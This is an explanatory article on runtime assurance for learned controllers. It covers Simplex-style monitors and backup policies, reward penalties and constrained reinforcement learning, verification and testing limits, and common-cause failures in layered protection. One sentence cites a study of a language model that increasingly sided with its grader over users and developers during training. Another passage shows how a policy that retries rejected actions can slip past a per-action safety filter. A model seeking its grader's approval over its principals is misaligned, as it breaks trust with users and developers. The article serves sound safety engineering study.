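# Independent safety layers for learned controllers: certified controllers, interlocks and verified backup policies

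## What is a safety layer around a learned controller?

A safety layer is the part of an automatic control system that can overrule the main controller to prevent a disaster. Engineers add one when they cannot show that the main controller will always act safely, which is usually the case when it is a neural network trained on data or by trial and error. Most safety layers contain a monitor that watches the machine and a simpler controller that can take over. Many also include a hardware device that blocks certain actions. This practice is called runtime assurance because the assurance comes from supervising the controller while it runs.

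### Control loops, policies and rewards

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the physical system, which engineers call the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a distillation column or a patient's blood glucose. The controller turns the measurements into an action, such as a valve setting or a steering angle, and actuators carry it out. The plant responds and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. The state of the plant is the information needed to predict what it will do next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough.

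A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule and can often analyse it on paper. In a learned policy, the rule is encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights set by training. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a policy. The designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total. The reward for a driving policy might go up for arriving quickly and down for burning fuel.

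Rewards suit losses that can be traded against each other, as when enough saved fuel makes up for a late arrival. A collision is a catastrophic event, an outcome the design must prevent however much performance suffers. In a chemical plant, an off-specification batch is a tradeable loss and an explosion is a catastrophic event. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the subject, lists loss of life, property damage and environmental harm among the unacceptable losses. It also gives the standard in commercial aviation, where designers must deal with any such failure unless it is "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so nobody can show that a learned policy meets this standard by running it and counting the accidents.

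### A car and a wall

The standard example, which Hobbs and colleagues also use, is a car driving straight at a wall. A learned policy drives the car and earns reward for stopping close to the wall in as little time as possible. Before each action takes effect, the monitor checks whether the brakes could still stop the car before the wall after that action. If so, the action goes through; otherwise, the monitor hands control to the backup policy, which brakes as hard as it can. Once stopped, the car is in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without a catastrophic event. The car might also have an interlock, a device that acts on one fixed condition, such as a proximity switch that cuts the engine whenever something is within half a metre of the bumper. A similar device keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift is moving.

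Drawn as a line, the arrangement looks like this:

learned policy → monitor (passes the action, or substitutes the backup policy's) → interlock → engine and brakes

Authority increases from left to right. The learned policy can overrule nothing, the monitor can overrule the learned policy, and the interlock can block a command from either controller. The interlock's power extends to the backup policy because an emergency manoeuvre can itself do harm. Hobbs and colleagues describe a robot physically attached to another machine, where a sudden evasive movement might damage both. A human supervisor, where there is one, may have authority over the whole system. For example, the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system flies a recovery when the jet is about to hit terrain, but the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

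The monitor must keep the car inside the recoverable set, the states from which the backup policy can still avoid a collision. This is stricter than keeping it inside the constraint set, the states in which the catastrophic event has not happened. A car two feet from the wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, but it would need about 125 metres to stop at a hard braking rate of 8 metres per second squared. The recoverable set depends on the backup policy as much as on the wall, so weaker brakes would shrink it.

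Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute much of the caution of these systems to checking whether a backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the main controller would have stayed safe by itself. The system may therefore intervene when the learned policy was about to brake anyway. Such an unnecessary intervention is a false trip, and operators who see many of them lose patience with the system.

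A layer that checks every proposed action is called a safety filter, and it can correct a bad action instead of replacing it entirely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, distinguishes designs that transfer control to a backup from designs that correct the command and leave the learned policy in charge. In the car, a backup would brake hard, while a correction might cut the throttle from 60 per cent to 20.

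The literature uses inconsistent names for the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues found the main controller called "advanced", "nominal", "complex" and "unverified", and the backup called the "recovery", "reversionary" or "safety" controller. Some papers call the main controller the "baseline controller", a name that others give to the backup. The terms "recovery" and "reversionary" do mark a real difference. A recovery controller deals with the emergency and gives control back as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller stays in charge and finishes the job less well.

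Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a safety layer if a simple controller can do the job or if ordinary testing can cover the main controller exhaustively, because the layer adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker. They also don't regard it as an excuse for using a main controller that nobody trusts.

### Verified, validated, certified

In arguments about whether a safety layer works, verifying a component means showing that it meets its specification, and validating it means showing that the specification and the plant model behind it fit the real use. Hobbs and colleagues use the traditional engineering questions "did we build the system right?" for verification and "did we build the right system?" for validation.

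The car example shows how a verified monitor can still fail if its assumptions haven't been validated. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the braking rate. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, so the monitor should step in before *d* − *v*²/2*a* falls below zero. An engineer can prove that the software does exactly this with *a* set to 8 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the monitor allows 25 metres for stopping. If ice cuts the braking rate to 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres and hits the wall. The proof is still correct, but nobody validated the assumed braking rate for winter.

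Certification has two meanings, and papers switch between them. In control theory, a certificate is a function of the state that, if it meets certain conditions, proves the plant will stay safe. The expression *d* − *v*²/2*a* is a small example. According to the *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), such a function typically supplies both the monitor's test and the information needed to compute a fallback action. In aviation, medicine and nuclear power, certification is an authority's decision that a product conforms to a set of standards. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses both meanings in its opening pages, the mathematical one in a "certified set" of actions and the regulatory one in "re-certification" of the control loop.

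Neither kind implies the other. A mathematical certificate may not even have a proof of correctness. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites an earlier system that carried no guarantee of correctness because nobody had formally verified its certificate functions. The regulatory rules for learned components are unfinished. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites guidance from the European and American aviation authorities and describes a joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. From here on, "certified" means approved by an authority, "verified" means proven, and "certificate function" means the mathematical object.

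### The shutdown system and the Simplex architecture

The modern safety layer combines two engineering traditions. The older one comes from process plants and nuclear power stations, which keep the shutdown system separate from the system that runs the process. When pressure, temperature or level starts to leave its design range, the shutdown system closes valves and isolates the section. It reads instruments that the control system does not use. The United States includes this principle in its reactor design criteria as criterion 24, titled "Separation of Protection and Control Systems" in the text CustomsMobile reproduces.

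*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) explains why separation helps. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. The effort of checking software grows much faster than its size, so engineers could verify the safety software with a rigour they could not have achieved for the control software or a merged system. The paper's broader claim, that dividing a program into modules only moves complexity into the connections between them, is a conjecture, and the paper acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of complexity. The Darlington figures are still enough to support the practical case for separation. The paper also reports pressure to relax the separation, which it says came from manufacturers, not regulators.

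The second tradition began in the early 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were studying factories and defence systems that could not risk updating their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that turned down a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. The usual protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help because of what Sha and his colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the copies are upgraded, the vote cancels the improvement, but if the majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version brings down the whole system.

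The Simplex architecture lets new software control a plant as long as the plant stays within bounds that an old, trusted controller can handle. It has three components: an advanced controller, which normally runs the plant and need not be trustworthy; a simple, well-understood backup controller; and decision logic, which monitors the plant and switches to the backup before the plant leaves those bounds. The 1995 design routed all of the new software's outside communication through a "safety unit" so that the unit could confine the software. Its developers demonstrated the design on a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps moving its base. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it ran, and reported that nothing the audience did could make the balancing worse. A pendulum is an easy test case, though,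 because it is a small plant with well-known physics.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrated it with sorting. A system runs a fast sorting program that nobody can verify, checks that the output is in order, and falls back on a slow, verified program if the check fails or time runs out. The result is always correct. Control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Simplex instead checks where the command would leave the plant, and allows any command that keeps the plant in a state the simple controller can handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software is meant to keep the aircraft inside the stability limits of a second controller, based on the control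 laws of the 747, which had by then flown for over 25 years.

The two traditions differ mostly in the plants they protect. A chemical process usually has an off state, so a safety layer can protect it by stopping it. Sha and colleagues intended their safety unit for plants that are not "fail-safe", where switching off causes an accident. Without control, a pendulum falls and an aircraft comes down, so the backup must be a working controller rather than a switch, which makes it much harder to verify. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the original Simplex papers and many recent ones for assuming a verified backup and correct switching logic, and points out that the guarantees do not hold without the verification.

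### Learned controllers in the advanced seat

Sha's group distrusted software because it was new. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the same approach to neural networks and treat learned components as untrustworthy "by definition". Networks misjudge objects that were absent from their training, attackers can fool them with small changes to the input, and the hardware that speeds them up delivers results at irregular times. The team ran the network under Linux in one compartment of a chip and put the monitor, the backup and the sensor and actuator connections in another, separated by a thin software layer called a hypervisor. They tested the design on another pendulum and on a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and the fallback prevented faults that came from the learned component. A nuclear engineer would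 notice that both compartments share one chip, but Nesti and colleagues point out that small vehicles often lack the space, weight allowance and power for two computers.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reports a similar result for a path-following robot whose policy had learned by imitating demonstrations. The Simplex layer kept the robot safe in simulation and on the physical machine, including when the team injected faults.

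*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a separation of "capability" from "authority". The learned controller supplies the capability, but it has authority over the machine only while the monitor can confirm the conditions for it. The survey *Physical AI* describes a scheme that adds a time limit. Many robot policies issue a short sequence of actions at once. In this scheme, each sequence has an expiry time, after which the safety layer withholds it unless it passes a new check.

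A safety layer appeals to anyone who retrains a policy every few weeks because the safety argument should apply to the layer, so a new policy can be installed without a new argument. Hobbs and colleagues made this claim in 2022. Wan and colleagues worked out when it holds and found that it does not hold for a common design. Suppose the layer tests each proposed action separately and wrongly passes a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. A policy that tries again after every rejection gets many chances to pass, even without any intent to evade the test. If all its proposals are dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent after ten tries and 92 per cent after fifty.

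Their remedy is to have the layer determine the set of permitted actions before it processes any proposal from the policy. The policy must reach the actuators only through the layer, and the backup needs its own safety argument from the design stage. Under those conditions, the probability of a violation over a run is at most the sum of *α*ₜ over all steps, plus *η*. Here *α*ₜ bounds the probability that the permitted set at step *t* contains a dangerous action, and *η* is the risk left over in the argument for the backup. The bound does not depend on the policy, so it holds even if a hostile policy replaces the original in the middle of a run. However, the risk at each step must be very small, because the risks add up. At ten decisions a second, a one-in-a-million risk per step comes to 3.6 per cent in an hour. If the layer calculates the permitted set exactly from the estimated state, all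 of the statistical risk comes from errors in that estimate, such as an error in the car's position.

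## Why not put the prohibition in the reward?

Nobody would need a safety layer if training could produce a policy that never causes a catastrophic event. Engineers have tried to get such a policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the event happens, by training under a separate limit on violations, and by proving that the finished network is safe. All three can make a policy safer, but only a proof can rule the event out, and so far researchers have managed such proofs only for small plants.

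### Penalties

Suppose the car's policy can take a shortcut that earns extra reward *G* but causes a crash with probability *p*, and the designer subtracts *C* for each crash. Training maximizes the average reward, so it favours the shortcut whenever *G* is greater than *pC*. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100 and warns that the agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. With that penalty, a shortcut worth 1 raises the average reward whenever the crash probability is below 1 per cent. To lower that threshold to one in a million, the designer has to make the penalty a million times the gain.

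Published rewards fall far short of this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the crash rate at which a driving policy would score no better than a car that stays parked. Under the most risk-averse reward they examined, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would still score higher than the parked car.

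If the penalty *C* is large enough, the best policy is not to drive, because every drive carries some risk. Knox and colleagues note that a car can learn this from an excessive penalty. *ROSARL* (2023) makes the best case for penalties by showing how to calculate the right size. Its "Minmax penalty" is just large enough that every optimal policy minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, regardless of the task's rewards. The size depends on how much control the agent has over where it ends up and on how long it takes to cross the environment. However, the lowest achievable probability may still be too high, and the result applies to optimal policies, while real training produces only an approximation based on what happened in the training episodes.

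When crashes are rare enough, a training run will usually contain none. Suppose the probability of a crash is one in a million per episode and a training run lasts 100,000 episodes. The chance that the run contains no crash is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90 per cent. In those runs the size of the penalty makes no difference, because it is never applied. A run that does contain a crash will usually contain just one, which suggests a crash rate ten times the true one. If the penalty *C* is a million per crash, the true average penalty is 1 per episode, but the measured average is 0 in nine runs out of ten and 10 in most of the rest. Estimating the average to within about 10 per cent would take around a hundred crashes, or 100 million episodes.

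A simulator can produce crashes more often, for example by starting episodes on ice or close to a wall, but this helps only with hazards the engineers thought of. Delay is also a problem because most training methods discount later rewards. At a discount of 1 per cent per step, a penalty that arrives 500 steps after the mistake loses more than 99 per cent of its weight.

### A budget for violations

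A constrained Markov decision process takes the catastrophic event out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds a cost *c*, which is positive when the plant violates a safety condition, and a budget *l*. The designer then looks for the policy that does the following:

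maximize E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ)] ≤ *l*

Here *r* is the reward, *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later steps. E is the average over starting states and episodes. The designer no longer has to decide how much saved fuel would offset a crash, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the budget.

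The weakness is that the budget limits an average, so it doesn't prohibit any particular violation. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else has a cost of 0, then without discounting the expected cost is the probability of a crash. A budget of 0.01 therefore allows an average of one crash per hundred episodes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) applies the formula to a plant with a maximum temperature and concludes that it gives only statistical guarantees.

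An average also does not show how violations are spread across episodes. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) used a budget of 25 violating steps per episode in tests on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. A policy could meet that budget with 25 violations in every episode, or with 1,000 in one episode out of forty and none in the others.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts the expected-cost budget with two other kinds of constraint. A chance constraint requires the plant to stay safe throughout with probability at least 1 − *δ*, and a hard constraint requires it to be safe at every step. Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard resembles a chance constraint with a tiny *δ*.

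In theory, a designer could get a prohibition by setting the budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if violations have zero probability. But the training algorithm has to estimate the average from samples, so the problem of rare events returns. Most algorithms turn the constraint back into a penalty by subtracting *λ* times the cost from the reward. They raise *λ* while the measured cost is over budget and lower it while the cost is under. With the one-in-a-million crash, the measured cost is zero in nine runs out of ten. In those runs, *λ* falls towards zero under any positive budget and stays at its initial value under a zero budget.

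Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of constraint matters on two simulated drone tasks and a simulated F-16 task. Each training method classified starting states as safe or unsafe, and a simulated flight from each state checked the classification. On all three tasks, the method with an expected-cost budget misclassified more unsafe states as safe than any other method. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it averaged about 28 violating steps per episode, slightly over its budget. Their own method aims for safety at every step, using a learned estimate of the worst future violation. It averaged 0.5 violating steps per episode on one task and 0.0 on the other.

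That is a big improvement, but it does not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues prove that a safety margin would keep unsafe states out if the learned estimate's error stayed below a known bound, but they say it is hard to know when such a bound holds. Choosing the stricter constraint was also not enough. Another method that aimed for safety at every step broke the speed limit at almost every step in two of its five training runs on one task.

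### Proving the network safe

A proof covers rare events as well as common ones. The usual technique for a controller in a loop is reachability analysis. The engineer starts with a box of states, such as every distance from 50 to 60 metres combined with every speed from 10 to 12 metres per second, and computes a new box that contains every state the car could be in one control step later. Repeating this gives a chain of boxes. If none of them contains an unsafe state, and the chain eventually adds no new states, the controller is always safe, provided the plant model is correct. The boxes are slightly too large, so the analysis never misses a crash, but it may report one that cannot happen.

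When a policy fails the analysis, the engineer can retrain it, but retraining changes its behaviour everywhere and may introduce new faults. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes local repairs instead. It works backwards from the violation until it finds a step where a different action would have kept the plant safe, changes the policy there, and runs the analysis again.

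Kresse and colleagues' test cases included a car whose trained controller had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a safety violation, but the analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. The tool repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing its action in 39 small regions of the state space, and the repaired version passed. Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether the original flaw was real or came from the oversized boxes used in the analysis, because the simulated runs almost never visited several of those regions.

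The results for adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another at a safe distance, are stronger. The tool repaired five trained controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front when started from about 96 per cent of the states considered in which a collision was still avoidable. The repair took 19 seconds on average when the tool was given only the definition of a collision. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making them safe did not reduce performance here. A further 200,000 steps of training aimed at safety produced no controller that was safe in all of its test runs.

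The cruise-control problem has two state variables, distance and relative speed. Kresse and colleagues also used a special kind of controller that divides the state space into cells and takes one fixed action in each. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, while the 16 variables of Li and colleagues' F-16 would give 10³². The analysis only has to visit cells the plant can reach, and it handled a spacecraft-docking problem with more than 300 million cells. Kresse and colleagues still call larger systems the most important challenge ahead.

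The cruise-control result shows that engineers can verify a learned policy directly when the plant is small and they have a good model of it. They can then repeat the proof in seconds after each retraining. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it holds that verification can prove the behaviour of traditional systems but not of AI systems. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make the narrower claim that formally verifying deep networks with large numbers of parameters is "not a practical reality". A car that steers by camera is much harder to verify than cruise control, because a proof would need a model of how every possible street scene turns into pixels.

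A safety layer also needs a model, but often a much smaller one. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe a delivery drone whose safety model can leave out the temperature and the destination, because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. They report that current methods handle models with billions of states. As with the car on ice, the guarantee holds only where the model is accurate.

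### Three billion hours

Without a proof, engineers have to rely on testing, which takes too long to establish very low failure rates. If a controller fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λn*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *λ* equals ln 20 divided by *n*, or about 3/*n*. So after *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

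Two papers established the argument in 1993, for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, a test with reasonable error rates would take 342 years.

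Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a real program's failure records that it would reach the target after 23 bug fixes, but that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much confidence an observer should draw from a failure-free test. If the observer has no prior opinion and the system runs for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand.

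An observer who starts with a more favourable opinion needs grounds for it, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual ones. Even a perfect record for a development method is limited evidence. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the expected chance of success in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

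The target is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Computers have become much faster since 1993. Ten thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through 3 billion hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible. The remaining doubts are about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result counts as a failure. A simulator that doesn't include black ice can run for 3 billion hours and provide no evidence about black ice. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical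 limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Exploration, retraining and wrong rewards

Learned policies pose some difficulties that the software of 1993 did not. One is that a reinforcement learning agent has to explore. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent discovers the consequences of an action by trying it, so a penalty for crashing has no effect on the policy until the agent has crashed. Engineers can let it crash in a simulator or keep a safety filter running during training.

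Another difficulty is that the controller keeps changing. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) observe that a traditional safety case depends on predictions made before deployment, whereas a system that keeps learning may later decide differently. Retraining also means that testing has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the only apparent way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is a long run without failures. If a company retrains its policy every week and runs it on 10,000 machines around the clock, each version collects 1.68 million hours. A week without failures then supports a failure rate of about two in a million per hour, which is some 1,800 times too high.

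A failure rate measured in one environment also does not necessarily apply in another, so testing a driving policy in Arizona does not establish its failure rate in Norway. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how much more demanding a new environment was.

The reward may also be wrong from the start. Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, at least 13 rewarded behavior that usually accompanies good driving instead of measuring the results. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a language model, which increasingly sided with its grader over its users or developers as reinforcement learning went on. More training does not correct these errors,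 because it optimizes the policy for the same faulty reward.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen distinguish "safe AI", which requires evidence that the learned component itself is safe, from "safe use of AI", which requires evidence that the whole system is safe whatever that component does. They worry that demanding safe AI forces engineers to restrict the network until it is hardly worth using, and that engineers still can't prove much about it.

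Winther and Fredriksen prefer a plant that already has a verified shutdown function separate from its controls, as some nuclear plants do. Engineers who add a learned controller then have to show only that the new parts cannot interfere with the shutdown function. A bad policy will shut the plant down too often, which they class as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. To limit these shutdowns, they keep the old control logic and have a monitor switch back to it before the plant gets near a shutdown.

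Many machines have no separate shutdown function. On these machines, the monitor and the old control logic must provide the safety, as in the Simplex architecture. Engineers must verify the switching and the backup, and also show that neither the learned policy nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable if the plant changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

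Their argument is least convincing for cars. They suggest that radar or laser sensors with simple rules could prevent collisions, and that a cable buried in the road could keep a car in its lane. Yet they also name autonomous driving as a case where AI may be the only realistic option. If the safety layer needs a neural network to recognize a pedestrian, someone has to show that this network is safe, which is the problem the layer was meant to avoid.

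Frequent trips are a safety problem as well as a reliability problem, because every trip is a demand on the safety layer, and the layer will fail on some of them. Suppose its probability of failure on demand is one in 100,000. If the policy triggers the layer once an hour, the plant has an accident every 100,000 hours on average. If better training reduces this to one trip in 10,000 hours, the accident rate falls to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aviation standard. Penalties and constraints are therefore worth using in training even though they guarantee nothing, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the layer itself can supply the penalties by marking down risky actions during training. Supporters of runtime assurance, including Hobbs and colleagues, do not claim that it makes the main controller's quality irrelevant.

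Dividing the problem this way also makes testing practical. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 hours without a rescue would support the policy's figure, and 300,000 successful rescues would support the layer's. A well-funded programme could run both tests, but not a test of 3 billion hours. Testing becomes impractical again if the layer has to be too reliable. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a required probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the layer is no more likely to fail in the situations where the policy fails. Both would fail on ice, for example, if the policy never encountered it in training and the monitor's braking model leaves it out.

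## What has to be independent, and how much does independence buy?

Engineers call a safety layer independent if it is no more likely to fail when the learned policy fails than when it works. Layers lose independence through common-cause failures, in which one fault or false assumption defeats several supposedly separate protections at once. The icy road is one example, and almost anything else the policy and the layer share can cause such a failure.

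### What a policy and its safety layer can share

Suppose the car's range sensor sticks at 60 metres as the car drives towards the wall at 20 metres per second. The policy keeps going because the road looks clear. The car needs 25 metres to brake, so the monitor keeps calculating 35 metres to spare until the car hits the wall. The same fault causes the danger and stops the monitor from detecting it. Nuclear protection systems guard against this by measuring physically different quantities, such as temperature in one channel and pressure in another.

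Extra sensors don't protect against a fault in software that processes all their readings. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the example of an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Airbus builds its flight controls from diverse software, but this algorithm had no diverse backup. A shared state estimate or a shared map carries the same risk. An error in the estimated position reaches both the policy and the monitor. If roadworks have closed a lane since the map was surveyed, the policy plans a path into the barrier and the monitor classifies the path as clear.

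When both controllers run on one processor, a crash can stop both, and a policy that takes too much computing time can delay the monitor until it is too late to brake. The hypervisor on Nesti and colleagues' rover addresses the timing problem but not a failure of the chip. A shared power supply can also stop both controllers. Process plants deal with this by using valves that need power to stay open, so that a power cut closes them, but an aircraft has no equally simple safe response to losing power. Shared actuators are harder still to avoid. If the brakes have worn out, the monitor can't stop the vehicle even if it brakes at the right moment. A chemical plant can install a second shut-off valve solely for the safety layer, but an aircraft has to use the same wings whichever controller is flying it.

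Even fully separate hardware can share a false design assumption. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and whichever one the system rated healthier controlled the pumps. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the useless pump commands and the discarded alarm to one mistake about how to judge a fuel computer's health. They suspect that the designers made the alarm conditional to avoid false alarms. If so, that precaution removed the independence of the one device that had detected the problem.

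People can be a shared component too. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, considers an operator who runs the process and is also supposed to respond to its alarms. The operator may rely on the control system's sensor, or may have to close a valve that belongs to another layer. Similarly, a team that writes both the controller and the monitor can build the same misunderstanding into each.

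### Layers of protection analysis

The chemical industry quantifies independence with a standard method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing to prevent the consequence.

That probability is the layer's probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any occasion when the layer has to act. A valve's probability depends on how often engineers test it. If a valve jams unnoticed once in 50 years on average and engineers test it every year, a jam lasts six months on average before they find it. The valve is out of action about 1 per cent of the time, so its probability of failure on demand is 0.01. Software doesn't wear out, so its figure is the share of demands it handles wrongly.

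A layer can be credited in the analysis only if it can stop the event by itself, if engineers can check that it works, and if it is independent of the initiating event and of every other credited layer. HSL stresses that the layer must also be independent of the process control system, and that independence must hold for each initiating event separately. A learned policy therefore can't count as a protective layer against its own mistakes. A monitor that reads the same sensors as the policy can't count as a layer against failures of those sensors, even if it can be fully credited against bad steering.

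Take a reactor whose temperature control fails once in ten years, with two automatic shutdown systems that each have a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. The accident frequency is

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

or once in 100,000 years. If the company's target is one accident in a million years, the analyst divides the target by this figure and finds that the plant needs another layer with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes this use of LOPA and examines what to do when several causes lead to the same accident. The causes add up: three that each meet the target separately produce three times the target frequency.

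The usual correction for common causes is the beta factor, *β*, the fraction of a layer's failures that also disable the other layer. If each layer has a probability of failure on demand of *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both fail separately. With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Without common causes it would be 0.0001, so a 10 per cent overlap makes the accident about eleven times as likely. The table gives the average number of years between accidents for the reactor.

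| Failures with a common cause (*β*) | Each layer fails 1 demand in 100 | Each layer fails 1 demand in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1% | 50,500 | 911,000 |
| 5% | 16,900 | 196,000 |
| 10% | 9,250 | 99,200 |
| 20% | 4,840 | 49,800 |

With a single layer the figures would be 1,000 and 10,000 years, so at a *β* of 10 per cent the second layer makes the plant about ten times safer. If the layers failed independently, it would make the plant a hundred or a thousand times safer. Making both layers ten times as reliable would then cut accidents by a factor of 100, but at a *β* of 10 per cent it cuts them by a factor of 11, because almost all the remaining accidents come from the shared causes.

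The beta factor covers only faults that the layers share with each other. A fault they share with the control system is worse, because it also causes the failure that the layers are meant to protect against. Suppose one in ten of the reactor's control failures comes from a temperature sensor that reads low, and both shutdown systems use that sensor. Those failures happen once a century, and neither shutdown system responds. The plant then has an accident every 100 years instead of the calculated 100,000, and better shutdown valves would not reduce that rate.

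Engineers can estimate *β* for valves and pumps from the records of similar equipment, but a newly trained network and its monitor have no such records. HSL warns that LOPA does not suit complex systems, because heavy dependence between failures violates its assumptions. Analysts find LOPA hard to apply even to storage tanks. After the 2005 explosion and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the regulator asked 15 similar sites to carry out a LOPA, and the inconsistent results caused concern. The British standards that followed, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, include an appendix on applying LOPA to tank overflow.

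### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

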